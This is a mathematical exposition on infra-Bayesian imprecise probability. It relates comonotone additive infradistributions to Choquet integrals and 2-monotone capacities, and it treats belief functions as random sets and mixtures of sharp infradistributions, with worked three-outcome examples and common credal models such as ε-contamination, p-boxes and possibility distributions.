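### Shared worst cases

De Cooman and colleagues prove that a crisp infradistribution is comonotone additive if and only if any two comonotone functions have a common worst-case distribution in its credal set.

To see why, suppose h is comonotone additive, and let P minimise the expected value of f + g. Then E_P(f) + E_P(g) = h(f) + h(g). Since E_P(f) ≥ h(f) and E_P(g) ≥ h(g), both must be equalities, so P is a worst case for both functions. Conversely, if P is a worst case for both, then h(f + g) ≤ E_P(f + g) = h(f) + h(g). The opposite inequality holds for every crisp infradistribution h, because h is concave and h(2f) = 2h(f).

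With three outcomes, you can check the condition by drawing the credal set. The distributions form a triangle, and each bound on the probability of an event cuts the triangle along a line parallel to one of its sides, so every edge of a core is parallel to a side. Conversely, a polygon with only such edges is the core of its own lower probability, which is 2-monotone because every lower probability on three outcomes is. So a crisp infradistribution on three outcomes is a Choquet integral exactly when its credal set is a point, a segment parallel to a side, or a polygon whose edges are all parallel to sides.

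Moving along such an edge shifts probability between two outcomes and leaves the third alone. The hexagon with corners at the six orderings of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 has only edges of this kind. But the triangle K₁ inside it has an edge from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (0, 2/3, 1/3), and moving along that edge takes probability 2/3 from the first outcome and divides it equally between the other two.

### A fair game with an unknown chance of a draw

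Suppose a player can lose, draw or win a game, with payoffs 0, 1 and 2. Call these outcomes a, b and c. The player knows that winning and losing are equally probable but has no idea how probable a draw is. The credal set K contains every distribution with P(a) = P(c), that is, every distribution of the form

(s, 1 − 2s, s), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1/2.

The payoff function f = (0, 1, 2) has expected value (1 − 2s) + 2s = 1 for every s, so its lower expectation is 1.

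The lower probabilities are easy to find. Each single outcome has lower probability 0, at s = 0 for a and c and at s = 1/2 for b. The pair {a, c} has probability 2s, so its lower probability is also 0. The pairs {a, b} and {b, c} each have probability 1 − s, so their lower probability is 1/2. This capacity is 2-monotone. Sorting the outcomes by payoff gives the order c, b, a with increments 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the Choquet integral of f is

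2×0 + 1×½ + 0×½ = 1/2.

The core of these lower probabilities contains every distribution in which neither a nor c has probability above 1/2. It is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and K is only the diagonal from (0, 1, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/2). The Choquet integral takes its worst case at (1/2, 1/2, 0), where the player loses half the time and never wins. This point is in the core but not in K, because the lower probabilities limit P(a) and P(c) separately and can't encode the constraint P(a) = P(c).

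Comonotone additivity fails in the same example. The payoff f is the sum of the indicator functions of {b, c} and {c}, which are comonotone. Within K, the event {b, c} is least probable at s = 1/2 and {c} at s = 0, so their lower probabilities add up to 1/2, while f has lower expectation 1. The distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0) minimizes the probabilities of both nested events over the core, but it isn't in K.

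A stronger monotonicity condition on the lower probability would not guarantee that a credal set equals the core of its lower probability. *Unifying practical uncertainty representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) describes the Möbius transform, which converts a capacity into weights on events by inclusion–exclusion. The weights are all non-negative exactly when the capacity is infinitely monotone. For the lower probability of K, the weights are 1/2 on {a, b}, 1/2 on {b, c} and 0 on every other event. This lower probability is therefore a belief function, but K is still smaller than its core.

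The same failure can occur when K is not a thin segment. De Cooman and colleagues require only that f have an expected value of at least 1, which means P(c) ≥ P(a). K is then the triangle with corners (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). As before, the lower expectation of f is 1 and the Choquet integral is 1/2.

They use the triangle to show that 2-monotonicity on events is weaker than the corresponding inequality for functions,

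h(max(f, g)) + h(min(f, g)) ≥ h(f) + h(g).

Let g be the constant 1. Then max(f, g) = (1, 1, 2) has lower expectation 1 and min(f, g) = (0, 1, 1) has lower expectation 1/2. The left side is 3/2 and the right side is 2, so the inequality fails. They prove that, for a crisp infradistribution, the inequality for all functions is equivalent to comonotone additivity. So 2-monotonicity identifies the Choquet integrals among crisp infradistributions, provided one checks it on functions as well as events.

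K and its core, like the triangle and the hexagon, show that probabilities of events don't determine expectations. Destercke and colleagues liken the core of a lower probability to a projection of the credal set on events, and many credal sets can have the same projection. If the lower probability is 2-monotone, exactly one of the crisp infradistributions that agree with it on events is a Choquet integral. Its credal set is the whole core, and it gives every function the lowest value that the event probabilities allow.

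### A safe lower bound

An agent that knows only the lower probabilities of its credal set can still use the Choquet integral, because it never promises too much. Let K be any credal set and ν its lower probability. Then for every f,

C_ν(f) ≤ E̲(f).

The bound holds because every P in K lies in the core of ν, and the first half of the sorting proof showed that E_P(f) ≥ C_ν(f) for every P in the core. That half doesn't use 2-monotonicity, so the bound also holds for credal sets like the one for the two coins. Similarly, the Choquet integral of f with respect to the upper probability is at least the upper expectation of f.

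*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) states this inequality as a lemma and adds that it becomes an equality when the lower probability is 2-monotone. The claim of equality is correct only if the credal set is the whole core. The fair game is a counterexample because its credal set is not the whole core, and the two sides of the inequality are 1/2 and 1 even though its lower probability is 2-monotone.

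This difference affects the measure of uncertainty that Chau and colleagues propose for machine learning. They integrate each function in a chosen class against the upper and the lower probability, and take the largest gap between the two integrals. For the payoff in the fair game, the integrals are 3/2 and 1/2, so the gap is 1, even though every distribution in K gives the payoff the same expected value.

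A maximin agent that replaces lower expectations with Choquet integrals can also make worse choices. Offered a choice between the fair game and a certain payment of 0.8, it would value the game at 0.5 and take the payment, giving up 0.2 in guaranteed expected value.

The loss can be a larger share of the function's range. Suppose f takes values on a fine grid between 0 and 1, and we know only that its mean is 1/2. For t below 1/2, the probability of f ≥ t is smallest when we put as much probability as the mean allows just below t and the rest at 1, which gives about (1/2 − t)/(1 − t). For t above 1/2, the lower probability is 0. Integrating over t gives a Choquet value of about (1 − ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.153, less than a third of the true lower expectation of 1/2.

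### What no single capacity can express

Every Choquet integral is crisp, so no capacity can represent a non-crisp infradistribution on all bounded functions. In such an infradistribution, a positive constant b can make the value of a bet grow more slowly than its stakes, and a mass λ other than 1 can make a guaranteed payment worth more or less than its amount.

The C-additive example h(f) = min(f(x), f(y) + 1/2) shows the effect of b. A bet that pays 1 on x and nothing on y has value 1/2. Raising the payoff on x to 2 or 10 leaves the value at 1/2, whereas a Choquet integral would multiply the value by 2 or 10.

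The cohomogeneous example h(f) = min(f(x), ½f(y) + ½) shows the effect of λ. If f is 3 at both x and y, then h(f) = min(3, 2) = 2, because the second a-measure gives f(y) a weight of 1/2 and puts the other half on a fixed value of 1.

The safe bound can also fail when h is not crisp. In the C-additive example, the capacity ν(A) = h(1_A) gives x the value 1/2. The Choquet integral of the bet that pays 2 on x is therefore 1, above the correct value of 1/2.

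For functions with values in [0, 1], however, the bound h(f) ≥ C_ν(f) holds for every infradistribution on a finite set. The level-set formula comes from writing f as a sum of indicator functions with non-negative weights that add up to max f. If max f ≤ 1, assigning the remaining weight to the zero function makes f a weighted average of functions whose h-values are known, and the bound follows from concavity. If max f > 1, the weights add up to more than 1 and the argument fails.

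Some cohomogeneous infradistributions can be represented by a capacity once an extra outcome is added. Every minimal point has λ + b = 1, so b can serve as the probability of an extra outcome at which every function has the value 1. This turns h into a lower expectation over an ordinary credal set on the larger outcome space. For example, if there is a single outcome x and h(f) = min(f(x), ½f(x) + ½), the extra outcome has a probability between 0 and 1/2, and the capacity that gives 1/2 to x and 0 to the extra outcome represents h. Other cohomogeneous infradistributions must still satisfy comonotone additivity on the larger space.

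### Continuous functions on a compact metric space

On an infinite space, an infradistribution is defined only on continuous functions, and indicator functions are usually discontinuous. The formula ν(A) = h(1_A) is therefore undefined for most events. De Cooman and colleagues give the example h(f) = f(0) on the interval [0, 1], which represents certainty that the outcome is 0. The only events with continuous indicator functions are the empty set and the whole interval, and their values are 0 and 1, as they would be under complete ignorance.

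The remedy is to approximate indicator functions from above. Let A be a closed set in a compact metric space X, and let

fₙ(x) = max(0, 1 − n·d(x, A)),

where d(x, A) is the distance from x to A. These functions are continuous and decrease to 1_A as n grows, so one can define ν(A) as the limit of h(fₙ). In the example, h(fₙ) = fₙ(0) = 1 for A = {0}, and the outcome 0 gets its correct probability of 1.

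The Choquet integral of a continuous function f depends only on the capacity's values on closed sets. The upper level sets {f ≥ t} are closed, and on a compact metrizable space every closed set is such a level set, as Gal and Niculescu (2020) point out in *Choquet operators associated to vector capacities*.

The condition that replaces finiteness is upper continuity. If closed sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … have intersection A, then

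ν(Aₙ) → ν(A).

Every capacity on a finite set is upper continuous, because a decreasing sequence of events eventually stops changing. Bosi and Isler (2001) note in *Continuous representability of complete preorders on the space of upper-continuous capacities* that an additive capacity on the Borel sets (the events generated by the open sets) is upper continuous if and only if it is countably additive.

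The representation theorem goes back to Zhou's *Integral representation of continuous comonotonically additive functionals* (1998). *Signed Integral Representations of Comonotonic Additive Functionals* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) extends it to functionals that need not be monotone. In the monotone case, the paper shows that every comonotone additive functional on the continuous functions on X is the Choquet integral for exactly one upper-continuous capacity on the closed sets. The functional needs no separate continuity assumption, because it is continuous under uniform convergence and, by Dini's theorem, continuous functions on a compact space that decrease pointwise to a continuous limit converge uniformly.

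Hence an infradistribution on X is a Choquet integral if and only if it is comonotone additive, just as in the finite case. To see that its capacity is 2-monotone, take continuous functions fₙ and gₙ that decrease to 1_A and 1_B. Concavity gives h(fₙ + gₙ) ≥ h(fₙ) + h(gₙ). The right side tends to ν(A) + ν(B). The level sets of fₙ + gₙ shrink to those of 1_A + 1_B, so by upper continuity the left side tends to ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B). Conversely, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if a capacity is 2-monotone, its Choquet integral satisfies the 2-monotone inequality for functions and is therefore concave.

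The credal set consists of all countably additive distributions P with P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every closed A. We don't need to treat distributions that are only finitely additive separately, because by the Riesz representation theorem, every monotone linear functional on the continuous functions on X is the integral against a countably additive measure.

Without upper continuity, the capacity would not be unique. De Cooman and colleagues approximate indicator functions from below instead of above. For h(f) = f(0), their capacity is 1 on every interval [0, 1/n] but 0 on the intersection {0} of these intervals, so it is not upper-continuous. Approximating from above gives an upper-continuous capacity that is 1 on {0}. Both capacities have the same Choquet integral on continuous functions.

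Requiring continuity along increasing sequences as well would exclude some ordinary infradistributions. Complete ignorance on [0, 1] is the sharp infradistribution h(f) = min f, and its capacity is 1 on the whole interval and 0 on every proper closed subset. The closed sets {0} ∪ [1/n, 1] increase to the whole interval, but their capacity stays at 0. Chau and colleagues require continuity in both directions on infinite spaces, so their definition of a capacity excludes this example.

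Zhou also studied the space of all upper-continuous capacities on X. Bosi and Isler cite the result that this space is itself a compact metric space, if convergence of capacities means that the Choquet integral of every continuous function converges. A limit of concave Choquet integrals is concave, so the 2-monotone capacities form a closed subset. Every sequence of Choquet infradistributions on X therefore has a subsequence that converges to a Choquet infradistribution.

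## Belief functions as random sets

Belief functions are the 2-monotone capacities that arise when a random process with known probabilities selects a set of outcomes and we know nothing about which outcome in the set occurs. In infra-Bayesian terms, they are weighted averages of sharp infradistributions.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

A mass function m on a finite set X spreads a total weight of 1 over the non-empty events. Each weight m(A) is at least 0, and the events with positive weight are the focal sets. The belief function of m adds up the weight of every set inside an event B:

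Bel(B) = Σ m(A), over all A ⊆ B.

The plausibility of B adds up the weight of every set that overlaps B:

Pl(B) = Σ m(A), over all A with A∩B ≠ ∅.

A non-empty set is disjoint from B exactly when it lies inside the complement Bᶜ, so Pl(B) = 1 − Bel(Bᶜ). The plausibility function Pl is therefore the dual of Bel.

Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, define a belief function instead as a capacity that satisfies

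ν(E₁∪…∪E_k) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) ν(∩ E_i for i in I), over all non-empty I ⊆ {1, …, k},

for every k ≥ 2 and all events E₁, …, E_k. This is infinite monotonicity, and the case k = 2 is 2-monotonicity. The two definitions are equivalent, for a reason that will be easier to see once we can compute m from Bel.

For the Ellsberg urn, Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, puts mass 1/3 on {red} and mass 2/3 on {black, yellow}. These two masses determine the whole table:

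| Event | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

The values agree with the lower and upper probabilities of the urn's credal set. If every focal set has only one member, Bel is an ordinary probability distribution. Putting all the mass on X represents complete ignorance, and Bel is then 0 for every event except X.

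### A chance event that selects a set

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, introduced the construction behind these definitions. Wagner and Tonn (2013), in *Constructing Lower Probabilities*, explain it by starting from a familiar case. If we know the probabilities p on a set Y, and each y in Y leads to a known outcome g(y) in X, we also know the probability of every event in X. Now suppose that for each y we know only a non-empty set Γ(y) of outcomes that are consistent with it. The outcome is certain to lie in B only if Γ(y) ⊆ B, so

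Bel(B) = p({y : Γ(y) ⊆ B}).

The mass m(A) is the probability that Γ(y) = A. In the urn example, Γ(y) is {red} if y indicates that the ball is red, and {black, yellow} otherwise.

Wagner and Tonn also show that Bel(B) is a lower probability. It is the smallest probability of B among all joint distributions of x and y that agree with p on Y and give probability 0 to any pair with x outside Γ(y). This is because x must be in B when Γ(y) lies inside B, but for every other y the joint distribution can place x outside B.

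*Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories* (Epstein and Seo, 2015) gives an example from economics in which such a set arises without an urn. Two firms decide whether to enter a market. Each firm's entry cost is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A firm that enters earns √η if the other enters too and nothing otherwise, where η is between 0 and 1. Both firms staying out is always an equilibrium, since neither gains by entering alone. Both entering is also an equilibrium if neither cost exceeds √η, which has probability √η × √η = η.

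A policy maker who knows η but has no theory of how firms choose between equilibria puts mass η on the set {both enter, neither enters} and mass 1 − η on {neither enters}. The event that both enter then has belief 0 and plausibility η. The firms might always enter when they can, never enter, or follow a rule that depends on their costs. Each of these behaviors gives a distribution in the core of Bel.

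### Recovering the masses

Möbius inversion computes the masses from the belief function:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| Bel(B), over all B ⊆ A,

where |A∖B| is the number of outcomes in A that are missing from B. For a single outcome, the mass equals the belief. For a pair, one subtracts the beliefs in its two members from the belief in the pair. For three outcomes, one subtracts the beliefs in the pairs and adds back those in the single outcomes.

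Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, works through an example in which Bel is 0.1 on {a}, 0.1 on {b}, 0.2 on {c}, 0.5 on {a, b}, 0.3 on {a, c} and 0.5 on {b, c}. The mass of {a, b} is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3. Similarly, {a, c} has mass 0 and {b, c} has mass 0.2. The whole set has mass

1 − (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) + (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.1.

The formula works because each Bel(B) is the sum of the masses m(C) over all C ⊆ B. When these sums are substituted into the formula, m(C) appears once for every B with C ⊆ B ⊆ A, with a plus or minus sign. If C is a proper subset of A, the two signs occur equally often, so these terms cancel and only m(A) remains.

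The same formula gives weights for any capacity ν, and the weights of the subsets of B always add up to ν(B). The two definitions of a belief function agree because, as noted earlier, the weights are all non-negative exactly when ν is infinitely monotone.

In one direction, the inequality implies that no weight is negative. If A has at least two members, consider the events A∖{x}, one for each x in A. Their union is A and their intersections are the proper subsets of A, so the inequality applied to them becomes m(A) ≥ 0. For a single outcome x, the weight m({x}) is ν({x}), which is never negative.

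Conversely, suppose that all the weights are non-negative. A focal set inside at least one of the events E_i contributes its mass exactly once to each side of the inequality, by ordinary inclusion–exclusion. A focal set inside the union but not inside any single E_i contributes only to the left side, so the left side is at least as large as the right.

### The Choquet integral as an average of minima

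The Choquet integral against a belief function has a simple form:

C_Bel(f) = Σ m(A) · min of f over A.

For a non-negative f and a focal set A, the upper level set {f ≥ t} contains A exactly when t is at most the minimum of f over A. So A contributes m(A) to Bel(f ≥ t) for t up to this minimum and nothing for larger t. Integrating over t gives m(A) times the minimum, and summing over the focal sets gives the formula. The formula also holds when f takes negative values, because adding a constant to f adds the same constant to both sides.

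In the urn, a $100 bet on "red or yellow" has a minimum payoff of $100 on {red} and $0 on {black, yellow}, so its value is 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 0 ≈ $33.33. In the fair game with an unknown chance of a draw, the lower probability has mass 1/2 on {lose, draw} and 1/2 on {draw, win}. With payoffs of 0 for a loss, 1 for a draw and 2 for a win, the minima are 0 and 1, so the integral is 1/2, the same as we found earlier by sorting. The formula needs one minimum per focal set, so it is quick when there are few focal sets.

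Epstein and Seo state that the core consists of all distributions obtained by dividing the mass m(A) of each focal set A among the members of A in any way. We can check this on a finite set, where these distributions form a closed convex set. The expected value of f over this set is lowest when each m(A) is placed entirely on an outcome in A where f is smallest, which gives C_Bel(f). The core has the same lower expectations, and a crisp infradistribution has only one credal set, so the two sets are equal.

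For example, the hexagon with corners at the orderings of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 comes from the belief function that has mass 1/3 on each pair of outcomes and mass 0 on every other event. There are eight ways to assign each pair's whole mass to one of its members. Six of them give the six corners. In the other two, each outcome receives mass from exactly one pair, which gives the uniform distribution at the centre.

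### Mixtures of sharp infradistributions

If h_A is the sharp infradistribution for the set A, the formula for the Choquet integral becomes

C_Bel(f) = Σ m(A) h_A(f).

On a finite set, belief functions correspond one-to-one to mixtures of sharp infradistributions. In infra-Bayesianism, the mixture of infradistributions hᵢ with probabilities ζᵢ is the functional Σ ζᵢ hᵢ(f), so every belief function gives a mixture of sharp infradistributions, with its masses as the mixing probabilities. Conversely, the value of any such mixture on the indicator function of B is the total weight of the sets A inside B, because h_A(1_B) is 1 if A ⊆ B and 0 otherwise. The mixture's lower probability is therefore a belief function.

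The mixing weights are unique because the functional h determines Bel(B) = h(1_B) for every event B, and Möbius inversion then determines every mass. A set of n outcomes has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so the belief functions form a simplex with 2ⁿ − 1 corners, one for each sharp infradistribution. Kroupa and Hable prove that the belief functions that come from random closed intervals also form a simplex, and characterise its extreme points.

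We can picture the mixture as a game against an adversary, whom the infra-Bayesian posts call Murphy. Chance first selects a focal set, and Murphy then picks the worst outcome in that set. If Murphy also chose the focal set, the value of f would be its minimum over the union of the focal sets, and the mixing probabilities would not matter. A bet on red in the urn would then be worth $0 instead of $33.33.

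### Capacities with values 0 and 1

On a finite set, the sharp infradistributions correspond exactly to the 2-monotone capacities whose only values are 0 and 1.

Let ν be a 2-monotone capacity that takes only the values 0 and 1. If ν(A) = ν(B) = 1, then 2-monotonicity gives ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ 2, so ν(A∩B) = 1. Let C be the intersection of all events with value 1. Intersecting these events one at a time shows that ν(C) = 1, so C is not empty. Every event that contains C has value 1 because ν is monotone, and every event with value 1 contains C by construction. So ν has its entire mass on C, and its Choquet integral is the minimum of f over C. Conversely, a sharp infradistribution assigns 1 to the events that contain C and 0 to all others, which makes it a belief function and therefore 2-monotone.

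The proof fails without 2-monotonicity. On three outcomes, let ν be 1 on every event with at least two members and 0 on the rest. The Choquet integral of f is then the median of f's three values, which is not the minimum expectation of f over any fixed set of measures.

The older infra-Bayesian posts also include the result that sharp infradistributions are extreme points of the crisp ones, meaning that none of them is a mixture of two different crisp infradistributions. To prove this on a finite set, suppose that h_C = p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are crisp and p is strictly between 0 and 1. Since h_C(1_C) = 1 and neither h₁(1_C) nor h₂(1_C) can exceed 1, both must equal 1. Every distribution in the two credal sets therefore has all its probability on C, so for every function f, h₁(f) and h₂(f) are at least the minimum of f over C. Their weighted average, h_C(f), equals this minimum,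 so h₁(f) and h₂(f) must both equal it.

### A 2-monotone capacity that is not a mixture

The sharp infradistributions are not the only extreme points of the set of crisp infradistributions on a finite set. If they were, every crisp infradistribution on that set would be a mixture of sharp ones. But some crisp infradistributions are not even Choquet integrals, and some Choquet integrals are not mixtures of sharp infradistributions.

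Let τ be the 2-monotone capacity from earlier that is 0 on the single outcomes a, b and c and 1/2 on pairs. Möbius inversion gives each pair the weight 1/2 and the whole set the weight

1 − 3 × 1/2 = −1/2.

So τ is not a belief function, and because the weights are unique, no other choice of sharp infradistributions can represent it. Each pair would need a mass of 1/2, since the single outcomes have none, and the three pairs would then have a combined mass of 3/2, which exceeds the total of 1.

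More generally, a capacity that is 0 on single outcomes and q on pairs gives the whole set the weight 1 − 3q. The capacity is a belief function only for q ≤ 1/3, but it is 2-monotone for q ≤ 1/2. The hexagon has q = 1/3, the largest value that gives a belief function.

Like the sharp infradistributions, the Choquet integral of τ is an extreme point of the crisp infradistributions. Suppose it is a mixture of two crisp infradistributions h₁ and h₂ with lower probabilities ν₁ and ν₂. Both ν₁ and ν₂ must be 0 on single outcomes. Lower probabilities on three outcomes are always 2-monotone, so

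νᵢ({a, b}) + νᵢ({b, c}) ≤ νᵢ(X) + νᵢ({b}) = 1 for i = 1, 2.

For τ the sum on the left is 1, so it is also 1 for both ν₁ and ν₂. The same holds for any other two pairs, so every pair has the value 1/2. Thus ν₁ and ν₂ both equal τ. Since the Choquet integral is a lower bound, h₁(f) and h₂(f) are at least C_τ(f). Their weighted average equals C_τ(f), so h₁ and h₂ are both the Choquet integral of τ.

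On three outcomes, τ and the seven sharp infradistributions generate every 2-monotone capacity. Let m be the Möbius weights of such a capacity. Single outcomes have non-negative weights, and so do pairs, by superadditivity. Applying 2-monotonicity to {a, b} and {b, c} gives m(X) + m({a, c}) ≥ 0, and the other pairs give similar conditions. If m(X) = −w for some w > 0, every pair therefore has weight at least w. Subtracting 2w times τ removes w from each pair and raises the weight of X to 0, so all remaining weights are non-negative. For q = 0.4, the result is a mixture of τ with probability 0.4 and the three pairs with probability 0.2 each.

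Once we allow τ, the mixing weights are no longer unique. For example, the lower probability of the hexagon is an equal mixture of the three pairs, but it is also a mixture of τ with weight 2/3 and complete ignorance with weight 1/3.

### Random closed sets

On an infinite space, every individual set may have probability 0, so a list of masses is not enough to describe a random set. A probability measure M on the collection of non-empty compact sets replaces the list.

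The Choquet–Kendall–Matheron theorem extends the correspondence to this setting. Epstein and Seo give a version for a compact metric space X. Let ν be a capacity on the Borel sets that is continuous along decreasing sequences, and suppose that its value on any open set is the supremum of its values on the compact subsets. Then ν is infinitely monotone if and only if there is a probability measure M on the non-empty compact subsets of X with

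ν(B) = M({K : K ⊆ B}) for every Borel set B.

The measure M is unique, and the Choquet integral of a continuous function f is

C_ν(f) = ∫ (min of f over K) dM(K).

Each compact set K corresponds to a sharp infradistribution, so this is again a mixture with unique weights. The theorem covers infinite sequences of observations from a finite alphabet because they form a compact metric space.

For example, suppose a gauge reports an interval of length 0.1 that contains the true value, and the interval's left end is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.9. We know nothing about where the value lies inside the interval. The belief that the value is between 0.2 and 0.4 is the probability that the interval fits inside this range. It fits if its left end is between 0.2 and 0.3, so the belief is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The plausibility is the probability that the interval overlaps the range. It overlaps if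 its left end is between 0.1 and 0.4, so the plausibility is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The lower expectation of the value is the average left end, 0.45.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Choquet-Kendall-Matheron theorem* credits David Kendall and Georges Matheron with independent proofs for random closed sets in d-dimensional space. In this setting, the theorem is usually stated in terms of the probability that the random set meets a given compact set K. This probability corresponds to plausibility, so the inequalities are the reverse of those for belief functions. *Scott functions, their representations on domains, and applications to random sets* (2018) gives the theorem for all locally compact Hausdorff spaces, and *Choquet–Kendall–Matheron theorems for non-Hausdorff spaces* (Goubault-Larrecq and Keimel, 2011) extends it beyond Hausdorff spaces.

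Belief functions and random sets have partly separate histories. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Glenn Shafer recalls that he proved a representation theorem for belief functions in his 1973 dissertation and learned a couple of years later that André Revuz, a student of Choquet, had published it long before. Hung Nguyen connected belief functions with random sets after reading the same dissertation.

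### Degrees of evidence

Dempster called his numbers lower probabilities, which suggests that they are bounds on an unknown probability. Shafer, whose 1976 book gave the theory its present form, read them as degrees of belief that come directly from evidence. On this reading, m(A) is the portion of belief committed to A but not to any proper subset of A.

In his simplest example, a witness says that a burglar was an insider, and we give probability 0.8 to the witness being reliable. We commit 0.8 of our belief to "insider". If the witness is unreliable, the testimony gives us no information, so the other 0.2 goes to the whole set {insider, outsider}. The degree of belief in "insider" is 0.8, and in "outsider" it is 0, because we have no evidence for it.

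Shafer extends this to any belief function with an example about coded messages. Someone picks a code at random, with known probabilities pᵢ, and uses it to send us a message. We don't know which code they picked, but we know that the message means "the truth is in Aᵢ" if they picked code i. If we still accept the probabilities of the codes after seeing the message, we commit pᵢ of our belief to Aᵢ.

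Shafer therefore objects to treating Bel as the lower bound of a set of distributions. He regards the theory of such sets as a different theory, in which one compares evidence with examples of unknown chances instead of unreliable witnesses and random codes. The witness example supports his view well because it contains no unknown chance that the burglar was an insider, so an interval from 0.8 to 1 has nothing to bound. Smith quotes Peter Walley, a leading defender of lower expectations, who wrote in 1996 that it is "misleading and unnecessary" to regard a belief function as the lower bound of a set of distributions.

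One of Smith's arguments for belief functions is that they are simpler than credal sets. If we have no evidence about how a coin will land, a belief function puts all its mass on {heads, tails}, and heads and tails each get degree of belief 0. A credal set represents the same state by the set of all distributions on the two results, which Smith considers roundabout. He accepts that credal sets can distinguish any two states that belief functions can, since different belief functions have different cores.

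The best argument for the set reading is that it can represent evidence that belief functions can't. Someone may know that no outcome of a three-way experiment has a chance above 1/2. The core of τ represents this exactly, but no mass function does. The closest belief function that treats the outcomes alike and never exceeds τ is the hexagon's, which allows an outcome to have a probability as high as 2/3.

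The set reading also doesn't require one of the distributions to be true. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their set from preferences between acts, and Epstein and Seo treat choice by a belief function as a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule. An agent who averages minima over focal sets and one who minimises expected value over the core therefore agree on the value of every bet. For a decision with fixed beliefs, infra-Bayesianism can use belief functions without deciding what the masses mean.

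The disagreement matters more when new evidence arrives, since the evidential reading supports Dempster's rule for combining masses. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, discusses a proposal by Jacques Dubucs and Shafer to explain the difference through betting. Degrees of belief can be read as odds at which one offers to bet, or as a judgement that no strategy for exploiting such offers will multiply its capital by a large factor. They argue that both interpretations work for ordinary probabilities, but that only the second works for belief functions and justifies Dempster's rule. Cuzzolin interprets belief functions as random variables for set-valued observations, and says that the question of interpretation is not yet settled.

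## Common hypothesis classes and where they fall

People usually specify a credal set through a simple model, such as a trusted distribution with a margin for error, rather than by listing the lower probability of every event. Some of these models give belief functions, some give other 2-monotone capacities, and some give credal sets that no capacity represents. Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026) point out in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* that belief functions, probability intervals, ε-contamination models and possibility distributions all have 2-monotone lower probabilities. The set X of outcomes is finite throughout the comparison.

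### Models that give belief functions

The ε-contamination model allows for a probability ε that something other than a trusted distribution P₀ generates the outcome. Its credal set contains every mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where Q can be any distribution. The mass function gives each outcome x the mass (1 − ε)P₀(x) and gives the remaining ε to X, so

E̲(f) = (1 − ε)E_P₀(f) + ε·min f.

For example, let P₀ be uniform on four outcomes where f is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The expected value of f under P₀ is 1.5, and with ε = 1/4 the lower expectation is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125.

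A second model divides X into blocks B₁, …, B_k and fixes only the probability pᵢ of each block. Its mass function assigns pᵢ to Bᵢ, so the lower expectation of f is the sum over i of pᵢ times the minimum of f on Bᵢ. The Ellsberg urn has this form, with the blocks {red} and {black, yellow}.

A p-box gives, for each r, a lower bound F̲(r) and an upper bound F̄(r) on the probability that an uncertain number is at most r. The mass function comes from drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1. A distribution with cumulative function F maps u to the smallest r with F(r) ≥ u. Using F̄ gives the smallest outcome that the p-box allows for this u, and using F̲ gives the largest. For example, suppose the number is 1, 2 or 3, the probability of 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the probability of "1 or 2" lies between 0.6 and 0.9. As u runs from 0 to 1, the interval between the smallest and largest outcomes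 is {1}, {1, 2}, {2}, {2, 3} and {3}, with masses 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. A distribution satisfies the bounds exactly when its outcome lies in this interval for every u, so the credal set is the core of the belief function.

Destercke and colleagues prove the same result for generalised p-boxes, which bound the probabilities of any nested sequence of events. They note that ordinary p-boxes work well for checking whether a quantity crosses a threshold, but much less well for checking whether it stays close to a reference value.

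A possibility distribution π gives each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome has degree 1. The corresponding lower probability is the necessity measure

N(A) = 1 − max of π(x) over x outside A.

The focal sets of a necessity measure are nested. If a, b and c have possibility degrees 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the masses are 0.4 on {a}, 0.4 on {a, b} and 0.2 on {a, b, c}. Shafer's witness, who is reliable with probability 0.8, gives "insider" degree 1 and "outsider" degree 0.2. A possibility distribution on n outcomes needs at most n − 1 numbers, but every event has either lower probability 0 or upper probability 1, so a necessity measure cannot give an event lower probability 0.3 and upper probability 0.6. Intersecting the credal sets of two possibility distributions removes this limitation, and Destercke and colleagues show that every generalised p-box is such an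 intersection.

### Distorting a probability

The contamination model multiplies the probability of every event except X by 1 − ε. Other models replace this multiplication with a convex function. Let φ be convex and non-decreasing on [0, 1], with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) ≤ 1, and define

ν(A) = φ(P₀(A)) for A ≠ X, and ν(X) = 1.

Every such capacity is 2-monotone. P₀(A) and P₀(B) both lie between P₀(A∩B) and P₀(A∪B), and the two pairs have the same sum. Since φ is convex, its total on the outer pair is at least as large as its total on the inner pair, so φ(P₀(A∪B)) + φ(P₀(A∩B)) ≥ φ(P₀(A)) + φ(P₀(B)). Raising the value of X to 1 cannot break this inequality, because if neither A nor B is X, then X can appear only on the left side, as A∪B.

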